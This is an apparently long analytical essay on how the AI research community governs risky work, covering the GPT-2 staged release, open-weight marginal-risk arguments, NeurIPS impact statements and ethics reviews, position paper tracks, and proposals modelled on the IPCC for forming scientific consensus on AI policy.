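The SIGCOMM committee that published a controversial study of internet censorship in 2015 had a simpler power, because it could have rejected the paper. The researchers' tool, Encore, was a snippet of code that website owners added to their pages. It made each visitor's browser try, in the background, to load something from a site that the visitor's government might block. As a result, a visitor in a repressive country might appear to have looked for banned material.

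The researchers had consulted university ethics boards, which concluded that the project did not count as research on human subjects. That left the decision to the networking experts on the committee, who had no agreed norm to apply.

Prunkl and colleagues report that by 2021, SIGCOMM and several related conferences required approval from an ethics board for research involving users or their data, and reserved the right to judge the ethics themselves. They rarely rejected papers on those grounds. Requiring board approval would not have helped much with Encore, since the boards had declined to review it. The conference's own ethical review might have helped, but only if the committee's members could agree on how much risk researchers may impose on people who have not consented.

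### The 2017 Asilomar AI principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, brought more than 100 AI researchers and scholars from other fields to the same conference centre. The organisers had collected recommendations from earlier reports and asked participants to comment on a draft list. At the meeting, small groups discussed and reworded the proposals. The organisers then surveyed all the participants and kept only the principles that at least 90% supported.

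The final list had twenty-three principles. One was that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. Others called for shared benefits, human control and an end to any arms race in autonomous weapons. Thousands of people later signed the list, and in 2018 California's legislature passed a resolution supporting it. But the principles did not define what counted as cutting corners, assign anyone to check for it or set any penalty, and the resolution created no legal duties.

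The 90% threshold may have contributed to this. Participants whose organisations would lose from a specific rule could block it if they made up just over a tenth of the meeting. Almost nobody had reason to block a general aim. Yet the 2025 biotechnology meeting set its threshold at about 10% and produced no mechanism either. A low threshold lets specific proposals pass but doesn't give anyone a reason to obey them. In 1975 the participants voted on containment levels that their own laboratories would have to use, and they had good reason to expect the NIH to follow up.

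### GPT-2 and the publication of AI research

OpenAI made a more concrete attempt in February 2019. It had trained GPT-2, a program that continues a piece of text, and feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It therefore chose a staged release, starting with a paper and a small version of the model and holding back the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). OpenAI published two larger versions in May and August, while outside researchers studied misuse and ways to detect machine-written text, and released the full model in November. It reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then.

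Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity or of hampering academic work. Others pointed out that delaying the release would work only if nobody else built the same model. In August 2019 two Brown University graduates released their own copy of the largest GPT-2 model, at an estimated computing cost of about $50,000. OpenAI had shown that a company could delay a release and learn something in the meantime, but it had not created a rule for anyone else. In 2020 it began selling access to its next model, GPT-3, over the internet without giving customers a copy.

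The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and research institutes, then tried to develop shared norms for when to publish risky work. It consulted researchers and described several alternatives to immediate release. A researcher could wait until safeguards were ready, set a release date in advance, or give access only to people who asked for it.

It also looked at how other fields handle the problem. In computer security, a person who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker before telling the public. AI researchers often have nobody equivalent to tell. If someone invents a way to make realistic fake video, the weakness is in human eyesight, which no company can repair. The Partnership also listed ways a careful researcher could lose out. A competitor might launch a similar system during the delay, or a conference might reject a paper because its authors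 had withheld their data. A company could also claim to be acting responsibly when it only wanted to protect its intellectual property.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) held two workshops and sent in its own proposals. It suggested that peer reviewers set tougher requirements for papers they consider riskier, and that publishers keep a record of papers they reject as too dangerous. The first proposal resembled the 1975 rule that precautions should match the risk, but the institute offered no scale of risk.

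Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations:

1. Authors should report more about their work, including its purpose, its possible consequences and the computing power used.
2. Researchers should make it normal to discuss harmful consequences.
3. Research leaders should review those consequences earlier in a project.
4. Leaders should commend researchers who identify them.
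5. Conferences and journals should add the consequences to their criteria for peer review.
6. They should also set up a separate review process for risky papers.

The Partnership acknowledged the lack of agreement behind the list. Some researchers it had consulted thought the consequences of their work were not their concern. Many more agreed that AI should benefit people but "often strongly disagreed" about strategy and how to balance openness against harm. The Partnership offered its recommendations anyway because AI research was moving quickly.

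Conferences were the easiest place to put the Partnership's recommendations into practice, and NeurIPS already had a checklist and was developing its ethics review. The other recommendations depended on the goodwill of authors and their managers. The Partnership also left sorting AI research into risk levels for later, whereas the biologists at Asilomar had started by sorting their experiments this way. Without risk levels, reviewers have no agreed way to tell which papers need extra scrutiny.

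### A review board for foundation models

By 2022 some developers shared nothing, some sold access to their models, and others let anyone download them. That May, Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and two Stanford colleagues called for community norms on the release of foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. As a first step, they proposed a review board. A researcher who wanted access to a model would explain the purpose of the study, the kind of access it needed and how to manage the risks. The board would discuss the request and make a recommendation, and the developer would decide.

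This proposal came closer to a mechanism than the 2017 principles because it specified who would act and in what order. But participation was voluntary, and developers could overrule the board. No such board appears to have started work. In February 2023 Meta tried something similar on its own. It gave the weights of its LLaMA model (the learned numbers needed to run it) to researchers whose applications it approved. Within about a week, someone had posted them online for everyone. That July Meta offered the next version for general download under a licence. A board could have chosen the recipients more carefully than Meta did, but a single dishonest recipient could still have leaked the weights.

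### Marginal risk and open-weight models

Models whose weights anyone can download are called open-weight models. Much of the argument about them turns on marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what is already available:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

A new model that can write convincing fraudulent emails adds almost no risk if criminals can already get equally good emails from a dozen other models, however harmful the emails are. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to assess such added risk. An assessor should identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, look for evidence of additional harm, ask how easily people could defend against it, and state any assumptions. When they applied this method to earlier studies of misuse, they concluded that the research did not provide enough evidence to show how much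 risk open models add.

The idea is a sensible check on alarming demonstrations, but it has a serious weakness when developers use it to decide on one release at a time. Suppose ten companies in turn each publish a model that raises the yearly chance of a major attack by one percentage point over the previous model. Each company can truthfully call its contribution small, but together they have raised the chance by ten points. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, and nobody can recall the copies already published.

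OpenAI used comparisons of this kind in August 2025, when it released its gpt-oss open-weight models. Before the release, its researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. The retrained model was weaker than o3, which OpenAI offered only as a service and had rated below its own threshold for high risk. In biology, it was slightly ahead of existing open-weight models. OpenAI treated these findings as support for release. They were better evidence than anyone had for GPT-2, but OpenAI itself ran the test, chose the threshold and decided whether to release the models.

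Supporters of open weights stress that outsiders can inspect the models, repeat experiments and build new products. The US government encouraged open-weight releases in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, partly because it hoped American models would become world standards. Opponents reply that a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model once other people have copies.

Use policies are one attempt at a compromise, letting a developer publish the weights but forbid certain uses. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, a document describing the model, but only 21.2% of the cards cited a use policy. More popular models were no better documented than others.

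Even a published policy may have little legal force. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the models in their sample had permissive open-source licences, which give everyone broad rights to use and change the model. A developer that also forbids certain uses may be contradicting its own licence. The Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which made up 19.2% of the sample, mostly had such licences, and their cards did not mention Alibaba's separate usage policy. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card, standard use policies and new licences that incorporate them. These would give developers a firmer basis for legal action, but it would still be hard for them to find out what people do with a model on their own computers.

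### Why recombinant DNA was easier

The biologists of 1974 had advantages that AI researchers mostly lack. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and many of the people who ran those laboratories could meet in one room. By 2019, two graduates with access to enough computing power could replicate GPT-2 while OpenAI was still delaying its full release. The number of people who can do the work matters less when somebody controls publication, as at SIGCOMM, but an AI developer can put a model online without a conference's approval.

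The biologists at Asilomar also faced less commercial pressure against caution than AI developers do now. According to the Asilomar statement, recombinant DNA had no practical applications yet, though some were expected. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, shows that the prospect of cloning genes was already creating tension between safety and commerce, so the difference is one of degree, though still large. A biologist who waited until 1976 lost some time and perhaps a discovery, while an AI company that waits can lose customers to a rival.

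The NIH's control of funding was probably the most important advantage, because it let the agency turn a recommendation into a condition of doing the work. Large AI companies pay for their own research, so a public funder could impose rules on university projects but not on most of the expensive models.

The hazard was also easier to measure. Researchers could test how many weakened bacteria survived outside the laboratory and set a limit of one in 100 million. Nobody has a comparable number for the harm a language model will do, and estimates of how much risk it adds depend heavily on what the assessor assumes criminals could already do.

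Recombinant DNA had all of these advantages, so we cannot tell from it which were necessary. Mirror life is a better test because it has only some of them. Few laboratories work on it, little money is at stake in the organism itself, and several funders are willing to refuse grants, but there is no safe way to measure the hazard and no single funder covers every country. If biologists and governments still agree on a binding limit, AI researchers may not need a precise measure of risk to get a limit of their own.

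## What did NeurIPS learn from requiring impact statements?

In 2020 NeurIPS used its control over publication to make authors write about the social consequences of their work. It changed the rule a year later, and researchers studied what authors did under both versions, so the evidence on how such a requirement works is unusually good.

### The 2020 rule

The call for papers required every submission to include a statement of the work's potential broader impact, covering its ethical aspects and future consequences for society. Authors had to discuss both good and bad outcomes. In its FAQ for authors, NeurIPS (2020) said the statement would not count towards the eight-page limit. Authors whose work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application, could write that a discussion was not applicable. NeurIPS also promised not to reject any paper solely because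 of its statement.

NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) told reviewers to record whether each paper adequately addressed the impact of the work, answering yes, no or only partially. Reviewers also had to flag papers that raised ethical concerns, such as methods that create unfair bias or are primarily meant to injure people, without letting those concerns affect their scores. If the area chair agreed with the concerns, specialists in ethics and machine learning also reviewed the paper. The conference would accept it only if they assessed it positively, according to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020).

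NeurIPS could therefore not reject a paper for a poor impact statement, but it could reject one on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution", according to the call for papers quoted in Ofer (2020). *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) describes these two rules as conflicting and likely to confuse authors. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues) mistakenly states that NeurIPS could not reject papers solely on ethical grounds until 2021, although it had already done so in 2020.

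For that first ethics review, the organisers appointed an adviser and invited 22 ethics reviewers. They sent the reviewers only the flagged papers that had strong technical reviews, 13 in all. They rejected four and accepted seven on conditions, such as a clearer discussion of risks or the removal of a problematic dataset. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, quotes the organisers' view that the review was a success. Fortnow was less sure. He thought a conference could reasonably reject authors who had broken professional ethics, but that this is not far from rejecting a paper because reviewers dislike its question or results. The organisers' account did not give enough detail for an outsider to tell which kind of rejection the four papers had received.

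### What authors wrote

The 2020 conference published 1,898 papers. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, used software to extract the impact statement from each one, and matched each paper with its subject area and its authors' institutions. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest was the 4,337-word statement in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, some of whose authors had worked mainly on analysing misuse, fairness and energy use.

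Ashurst and colleagues read all 361 statements of 60 words or fewer to find out how many authors had declined to write a real one. They counted any longer statement as an attempt, however empty it was. By their count, 185 papers, about 10% of the total, opted out, although 45 of these were borderline. The rate was 25% in theory and 24% in optimisation, but only 2% in applications and 1% in social aspects of machine learning. Theorists had explicit permission to opt out, so it is to the rule's credit that three-quarters of them wrote something that counted as an attempt.

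They also measured tone by counting synonyms. The average statement contained 4.6 words meaning "positive" and 3.6 meaning "negative", and 1.3 meaning "strength" and 0.6 meaning "limitation". They acknowledge that this measure is crude. For example, it misses the benefit when an author mentions a use in healthcare and expects readers to see why it is good. The counts are consistent with what Nanayakkara and colleagues found when they read a sample of the statements, which was that some authors discussed no harms at all.

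The authors were concentrated in a few places. Of the 1,898 papers, 67% had an author at a North American institution, while only three had an author in Africa. Google contributed to 13% of the papers, and more than 28% had an author from Google, Stanford, Microsoft, MIT or Berkeley. About a third had both university and company authors. If staff at a few institutions overlook a type of harm, or prefer not to mention it, it could be missing from a large share of the statements.

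Nanayakkara and colleagues read impact statements in random order and sorted passages into themes, stopping after 300 because new statements were adding little. Bias came up in 24% of them, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and jobs in 6%, according to a summary by Ashurst and colleagues. Some authors were specific, including a team that described how its method could affect parole decisions. Others named a whole field, such as crowdsourcing, without explaining what would change in it. Many discussed technical benefits, such as a more robust system, but did not always say who might be safer as a result.

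One researcher did most of the sorting into themes and two colleagues checked it in regular meetings, so another team might have chosen different themes. Both studies covered only accepted papers, about a fifth of the more than 9,400 submissions to NeurIPS, and the statements in the rest may have been worse. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite the organisers' figure that about 9% of submissions lacked the compulsory impact section.

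### How much thought went into the statements

The length of an impact statement may not show how much thought went into it. In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) asked researchers how they had approached writing their statements. They advertised an anonymous online survey through email lists, Slack and social media, and received 50 responses, 37 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS.

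Thirty-one of those 37 had written the statement without help from outside their author team. The vast majority had spent less than two hours on it. More than three-quarters believed the statement had played no part in the decision on their paper, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would assess it. Some resented the task, including one who wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others said it had made them think about the effects of their research, and some supporters valued this most.

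Fifty volunteers cannot represent the researchers behind more than 9,000 papers, and people with strong feelings are more likely to answer such a survey. Abuhamad and Rheault didn't check whether their respondents resembled NeurIPS authors in general. But the answers make sense given the incentives. Authors knew that careful work on the statement would not help them and that they would not be rejected for doing it badly, so most had little reason to spend a day on it.

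Better guidance might have helped. When Abuhamad and Rheault asked what would have been most useful, 92% wanted examples of good statements. Examples can show willing authors what to think about, but they can also let unwilling authors avoid thinking. One respondent predicted that authors would use earlier papers for "inspiration" and that the statements would become a formality.

### From a statement to a checklist

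The organisers of the 2021 conference dropped the compulsory section after concluding that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they wrote about it. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explain that they read the feedback from NeurIPS's survey of 2020 authors, looked at what other research communities did and talked to researchers inside and outside the field. They also listened to the discussion at the AI Broader Impacts Workshop (2020), which had invited papers on how worries about harm should affect the way researchers choose, conduct, evaluate and publish their work.

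The organisers drafted a checklist with input from dozens of researchers, and volunteers tested it on their own papers. Authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "n/a" and can add a short justification. The questions include whether they have described the limitations of their work, shared their code and discussed possible harm to society. NeurIPS (2021) also asked authors to comment on whether their data contained personal information or might encode bias. The organisers put the checklist into the paper template, hoping that authors would think about the questions early.

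Authors could now discuss harms anywhere in the paper, but the discussion counted towards the page limit. The organisers raised the limit from eight pages to nine to make room for it. Ashurst and colleagues pointed out that authors could use the extra page for something else.

The organisers had gathered opinions, changed the rule and explained their reasons in public, which was close to the process that Prunkl and colleagues had asked for. But their announcement contains no figures from the author survey, so readers could not see how many authors had wanted the change or what they had objected to. The organisers also could not use the main evidence, because they announced the checklist in March 2021, before Nanayakkara and colleagues or Ashurst and colleagues had published their studies. Ashurst and colleagues later wrote that a single year, with little guidance for authors, was not enough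 to judge what impact statements could achieve.

Liu and colleagues used software to search papers and appendices from 2021, when the section was optional, for phrases such as "societal impact" and "negative impact". They found a discussion in 768 papers, or 32.9%, whereas 90% of the 2020 papers had at least attempted one. The two figures come from different methods. The software could have missed authors who used other words, although the team read a dozen of the papers it hadn't flagged and found no discussion. The new page limit may also have discouraged some authors. Still, the fall is so large that many of the 2020 authors probably wrote about impacts only because they had to.

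The team then read 231 of the discussions, chosen at random. The instructions now focused on harm, but 36% of the discussions covered benefits, and some covered nothing else. In 14%, authors warned that malicious people could misuse their work, for instance to make fake videos. Only 11% proposed a way to reduce a harm, and only five of the 231 described something the authors had already done to reduce one. In one of those five, the authors had designed a less wasteful algorithm because training large models uses so much energy.

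Authors often passed responsibility to someone else. Some told practitioners to take care without saying how, and others left the problem to future research. A paper on clustering, a way of sorting data into groups, stated that all such methods can raise problems of fairness and privacy and that its own method added no new ones. Companies make the same marginal-risk argument when they release open-weight models, and it has the same weakness here. Each paper may add very little, but the field and its problems come from all the papers together.

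### Whether ethics review changed the research

The 2021 organisers also expanded ethics review. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji et al., 2021) calls it "educational, not prohibitive". The organisers recruited 105 ethics reviewers. Technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, and every flagged paper received an ethics review, even if it had little chance of acceptance. The organisers conditionally accepted eight papers on ethical grounds, and all eight were eventually accepted. They rejected one on ethical grounds because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes in time.

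Some papers did change in response to ethics reviews. Liu and colleagues read all 96 publicly available reviews, which covered 50 papers. Two-thirds of the reviews recommended adding something, often more discussion, while only 6% recommended removing something. Authors replied to 56 of the reviews, and each time they were willing to adopt at least some of the suggestions. One team agreed to replace 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset that its creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. The team explained that it had used the dataset simply because an earlier paper had.

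These 50 papers probably make the process look better than it was. Another 215 papers went through ethics review, but NeurIPS rejected them and their reviews stayed private. Authors answered 58% of the ethics reviews in the public sample, but only 31% overall, according to Bengio and colleagues. Authors waiting for a decision have good reason to agree with a reviewer, and the organisers checked whether they had kept a promise only if the paper's acceptance depended on it.

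None of these studies tested whether researchers chose different projects because of the rules. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) offers the nearest thing to evidence. It reports that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had started their own ethics reviews and had cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus. Such reviews can happen early enough to change a project. But Luccioni and colleagues ran the NeurIPS process themselves, and they don't describe how much it influenced the other reviews.

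### Disagreement over the flag

Whether a paper received an ethics review depended heavily on who happened to read it. In the 2021 experiment, when two committees assessed the same 882 papers, one committee flagged 23 of them and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If they had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been

23 × 22 / 882 ≈ 0.6 papers

so the flags were better than chance, but more than four-fifths of each list was different, compared with about half of each list of accepted papers.

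Some technical reviewers flagged papers for ethics review because the results were badly presented. Others overlooked papers that used withdrawn datasets, and the organisers found these papers late in the process by searching for the datasets' names. About a quarter of the time, two ethics reviewers who read the same paper disagreed on whether it had an ethical issue.

The problem continued in 2022, when technical reviewers flagged 419 papers in the main track. For 115 of these, nobody had selected a category of concern, so the organisers examined them by hand and found no apparent ethical issue in 103. About a quarter of all the flags were therefore mistaken, and possibly more, because some flags with a category could also have been wrong. In the separate track for datasets and benchmarks, reviewers flagged 81 papers and the organisers confirmed issues in 31. They considered the issues minor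 in two papers, serious in 25, and severe enough in four for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

Datasets may be easier to judge because a reviewer can ask concrete questions about them, such as whether the people in the photographs consented. Most main-track papers describe general methods, so a reviewer has to imagine how someone might use them.

The form was partly to blame, since reviewers could choose a category for a flag but had no room to explain it. People also disagreed about what the flag was for. Reviewers should use it rarely if it is an accusation, but whenever they are unsure if it is a request for advice. Luccioni and colleagues wanted ethics reviews to inform authors, not punish them. Yet some participants asked on OpenReview whether ethical issues alone could be a reason to reject a technically sound paper. NeurIPS had answered that question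 in its 2020 call for papers and acted on the answer that year, but the rule had not become widely known or accepted as a norm.

For 2023, the organisers made main-track reviewers name at least one area of concern. NeurIPS (2023) counted 502 flagged papers in the main and datasets tracks, or 3.77% of submissions, compared with 4.37% the year before. The organisers believed the fall showed that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but their figures are too weak to support that. The number of flags depends on how reviewers understand the flag as well as on the papers' content, and the organisers had just changed the form. Their totals for 2022 also differ from those published at the time, with 362 flagged papers in the main track instead of 419, and 112 in the datasets track instead of 81.

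### Whose standards

A conference with authors from dozens of countries also has to decide whose ethical standards to apply. About a fifth of the ethics reviews that Liu and colleagues read dealt with compliance, and in many of these the reviewers asked for more evidence that an ethics board had approved research on people or animals. But some countries have few such boards, so the 2022 organisers did not require authors to use one. Privacy and copyright laws also differ, and reviewers argued about whether researchers could train models on anything they could download from a public repository.

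No rule would be neutral across institutions and countries. A strict common rule could exclude careful researchers whose universities have no ethics board, while a rule that defers to local law would let authors in one country do what reviewers would condemn in another. Luccioni and colleagues thought NeurIPS should establish norms that educate authors about possible harms, not impose penalties or rigid procedures.

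The code of ethics, which NeurIPS published in 2023, combines the two approaches. In the 2026 version, authors whose research involves people must follow their own institution's procedures. If their institution has none, they can arrange something equivalent, such as a review by colleagues. They must pay participants at least the local minimum wage. Other parts of the code apply everywhere, such as the instruction that nobody should use surveillance to predict people's race, gender or sexuality.

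The code cannot settle every case, so ethics reviewers also have to weigh harm against scientific value. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) suggest first asking whether the harmful application is essential to the paper. Authors who only need something to classify can test their method on bird species instead of people's ethnicity. If the paper is about reconstructing people's faces from recordings of their voices, the application can't be replaced, and reviewers must decide whether the science is worth the potential harm, a question on which reasonable reviewers could easily disagree.

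### The rules in 2026

For the 2026 conference, NeurIPS kept the checklist and still did not require a separate section on broader impacts. It told authors to consider possible harms and let them discuss these anywhere within the nine-page limit. It expected authors releasing models with a high risk of misuse to include safeguards, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct. The code of ethics gave reviewers a more definite test for flagging papers than the 2020 question about "potential ethical concerns".

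The scoring rules have changed more than one would guess from the checklist. In 2020 reviewers had to score a paper as if they had no ethical concerns about it. In 2026 NeurIPS listed "unaddressed ethical considerations" among the possible reasons for giving the lowest score. An author who ignores an obvious harm therefore risks more, at least under the written rules, than one who wrote an empty statement in 2020. This partly fixes the weak incentives that Ashurst and colleagues criticised. It also gives more influence to technical reviewers, who had been very inconsistent in flagging ethical concerns.

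### How the community debated the rules

At its 2021 conference, NeurIPS held a panel for all attendees, *How Should a Machine Learning Researcher Think About AI Ethics?*, and invited them to bring questions from their own research so that the community could develop shared norms. The organisers acknowledged that the subject was hard, partly because harm often results from many papers together and is difficult to trace to any one of them. In 2022 the ethics chairs held an open discussion and planned to ask whether ethical concerns alone could justify rejecting a paper.

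These debates had some effect. Authors' complaints contributed to the end of the compulsory statement, and the organisers changed the form after reviewers complained about unexplained flags. But the organisers chose which views to act on. Meta and Stanford surveyed the same members of the public before and after a discussion, but nobody did this with the researchers, so there is little evidence that they changed each other's minds. The community mostly gave feedback to a small group of organisers, which is useful but closer to consultation than to deliberation.

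People in this debate now also have less evidence to draw on. In 2021 anyone could read the ethics reviews of accepted papers, so Liu and colleagues could study them. Under the 2026 rules, described in *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Ethics Reviewers* (Hyland and Moss, 2026), the conference does not publicly label flagged papers, and authors decide whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers. They do not have that choice with the ordinary reviews.

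A public flag could damage an author's reputation even if it was a mistake, as many have been. Luccioni and colleagues also worried that publicity would attract unhelpful comments, but they saw that public reviews teach other researchers what to look out for. Authors with the most critical reviews have the most reason to keep them private, so anyone who repeats the study by Liu and colleagues will probably see the milder cases.

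## Could a machine-learning conference form scientific consensus on AI policy?

Impact statements and ethics reviews deal with one paper at a time. Since 2024, ICML and then NeurIPS have also set aside places for papers about what the whole field should do and how governments should regulate it. Bommasani wants NeurIPS to go further and find out what experts agree on.

### Position papers

ICML opened its position paper track in 2024. In the first call, ICML told reviewers to judge whether a view deserved more exposure, regardless of whether they agreed with it. ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2024) reports 75 position papers that year and more than 2,600 papers in the main track.

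For 2026, ICML suggested regulation as a topic, including licensing and the monitoring of systems after release. Authors had to answer at least one credible opposing view in the main text. They also had to identify plausible steps towards their aim and who should take them, which pushes them to propose a mechanism as well as name a problem. According to dblp's *42nd ICML 2025* (2025), one of the 2025 papers chosen for talks argued that regulators of generative AI can learn from the regulation of social media, and another argued that AI safety should prioritise the future of work.

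NeurIPS followed in 2025 with its own position paper track. In *NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, the chairs, Engelhardt and Rudin (2025), asked what the field was getting wrong and how governments, armies, doctors and lawyers could use its methods for good or ill. The track received nearly 700 papers, of which 496 remained after withdrawals and early rejections. NeurIPS (2025) accepted 40 of these, about 8%, a third of the main track's rate. The chairs wanted to give each accepted paper more attention and a wider audience, but some researchers complained that such a small selection was exclusive and left out too many viewpoints.

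Authors also couldn't reply to their reviewers. The chairs had replaced replies with a survey, partly because of research suggesting that authors sometimes bully reviewers. The chairs read the survey answers before making decisions, but they had removed the only discussion that every author could take part in, even though the track was meant to encourage discussion. NeurIPS (2026) later reported that about 35% of reviewers did not respond. The chairs had to find emergency reviewers and announced their decisions late, so some authors missed the deadlines of other conferences.

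The 2026 chairs brought back the discussion between authors and reviewers. They recruited reviewers from the same pool as the other tracks and adopted a penalty for late reviewers, who could have the reviews of their own papers withheld. They put more weight on how well authors argued for a position and less on how much debate it might start.

The chairs also required people to write the papers themselves, using AI only for copy-editing or similarly small changes. Detection software classed every passage as containing AI-written text in 28.2% of the 969 submissions, compared with 8.2% of the 2025 papers that the chairs tested. The chairs then repeated the test with shorter passages, to avoid overstating the use of AI, and set cautious thresholds. NeurIPS (2026) rejected 178 papers outright and asked for evidence of human work on another 123. The chairs acknowledged "substantial disagreement"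 among researchers about how to handle irresponsible uses of AI, and the main track had a different rule.

AI makes position papers easier to write, which makes them a worse guide to researchers' opinions. Fifty papers calling for licensing could come from fifty convinced researchers or from a few people using a chatbot. The 2026 chairs gave extra scrutiny to people who had submitted several single-author papers.

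A position paper track can introduce thousands of researchers to a view they would not otherwise have come across, but it does not settle whether the view is right. Reviewers who accept a paper do not endorse its position, so a conference could publish one paper in favour of licensing and another against it, and nobody would ask the audience which was more convincing. It is too early to know whether the 2026 changes will improve the discussion, because NeurIPS does not open until 6 December 2026 in Sydney, and three days later in Atlanta and Paris.

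### Bommasani's proposal

In the paper that NeurIPS included in its 2025 programme, Bommasani argues that the conference should actively build scientific consensus on AI policy. He divides the scientific work behind a policy into three parts:

- **Generating evidence.** Researchers produce new findings, for example by testing whether a model can break into a computer network.
- **Synthesising evidence.** Experts collect the findings, judge their quality and explain them to policymakers.
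- **Forming consensus.** Experts work out which conclusions they generally accept, and where they still disagree.

NeurIPS produces a great deal of new evidence through its main track. It does little to synthesize existing evidence, because machine-learning researchers give surveys less prestige than new results. It does nothing to form scientific consensus, and Bommasani knew of no established process for doing so anywhere else in AI policy.

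The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to run evaluations that reflect "the state of the art", but experts have not agreed on which evaluations qualify. Bommasani uses this requirement and the choice of thresholds for which models a law covers as examples because both depend heavily on technical knowledge. He accepts that science cannot determine how much of a burden companies should bear.

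Bommasani says a consensus process must be legitimate, meaning that the participants are scientists and other scientists can easily join. It must also be credible, meaning that the result rests on evidence and outsiders have not imposed it. He thinks NeurIPS meets both conditions better than any alternative because it draws researchers from across the field and has an excellent reputation.

The first claim looks weaker since the dispute over NeurIPS's sanctions rule in March 2026. The China Association for Science and Technology and the China Computer Federation withdrew funding for scientists who wanted to attend and called for a boycott. Some Chinese scientists refused to help oversee the reviews. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), the effects lasted even though NeurIPS reversed the rule within four days. Bommasani had anticipated visa problems and suggested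 that people could take part online through OpenReview, but that would not help researchers whose professional body has told them to stay away.

Industry influence threatens the second condition. Bommasani thinks NeurIPS can manage this influence the way it manages conflicts of interest in peer review, where a reviewer with ties to an author does not review that author's paper. But if the question is which models a law should cover, everyone who works for a large developer has a stake in the answer. NeurIPS could exclude all of them, but it would lose many of the people who know the models best. Having them disclose their employers would be more realistic, and NeurIPS could publish answers from company and university researchers separately so that outsiders could see whether they differed.

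### Three pilots

Bommasani proposes three inexpensive trials to find out whether NeurIPS should take on this role at all.

The first is a standing working group of leading researchers and AI policy specialists. It would hold discussions all year, because a few days in December are not enough, and present its conclusions at a special session of the conference.

The second is a one-year track for work that helps form consensus. Authors could survey scientists' views on a particular issue, or combine conflicting studies to see why their results differ. They could also develop "if-then" protocols, in which people agree in advance what to do if certain evidence appears. For example, two researchers might disagree about whether AI models will soon help amateurs make dangerous viruses, but still agree now on a test result that would justify new safeguards.

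The third is a debate in the main programme on a question that divides researchers, with surveys before and after the conference. NeurIPS mostly offers keynote talks and panels, and Bommasani thinks a debate would attract more people and force them to deliberate.

NeurIPS does not appear to have tried any of these. Bommasani saw its position paper track as a possible home for policy research, but the track has become less suitable in one respect, because the 2026 call excludes literature reviews, a common way to synthesise evidence. The 2026 NeurIPS workshops include one on trustworthy AI evaluation, which is close to his first example. But workshops mostly bring together people who already study a subject, and they have no procedure for finding out what everyone else at the conference thinks.

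The debate with surveys looks like the best of the three to try first. It would cost little, and it would test whether researchers change each other's minds, which nobody measured in the arguments over impact statements. The organisers would also need to survey people who skipped the debate, to tell whether any change in opinion came from the debate or from something else that week, such as a new model or a persuasive keynote.

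### How the IPCC reaches agreement

Bommasani bases his proposal on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988 and has since produced six major assessment reports. Its authors assess what others have published instead of doing new research for the panel, and they follow rules that cover every stage of the work.

Before each IPCC report, a meeting of experts drafts an outline, and the member governments decide whether to go ahead. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors. An elected group of scientists called the Bureau chooses among them, and can add other experts known for their publications. The IPCC (2013) tells the Bureau to look for a range of scientific views, a mixture of newcomers and experienced authors, and a balance of regions and sexes. The authors should include at least one person from a developing country,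 and normally two or more.

The IPCC's authors work in three groups. One covers the physical science of the climate, another the effects of climate change and how people can adapt, and the third ways to limit it. Experts comment on the first draft, usually over eight weeks, and then experts and governments comment on the second. The authors must address every comment (IPCC, 2024). After the report is finished, the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and responses, so anyone can check how the authors dealt with an objection. Outsiders can't do this for most of the ethics reviews at NeurIPS.

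The authors meet several times and argue until they find wording they can all accept, rather than voting. To make this easier, they use standard terms for uncertainty, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. They also rate their confidence in each finding, from very low to very high, based on the strength of the evidence and how much experts agree. Authors who can't agree that something will happen may still agree that the evidence for it is weak.

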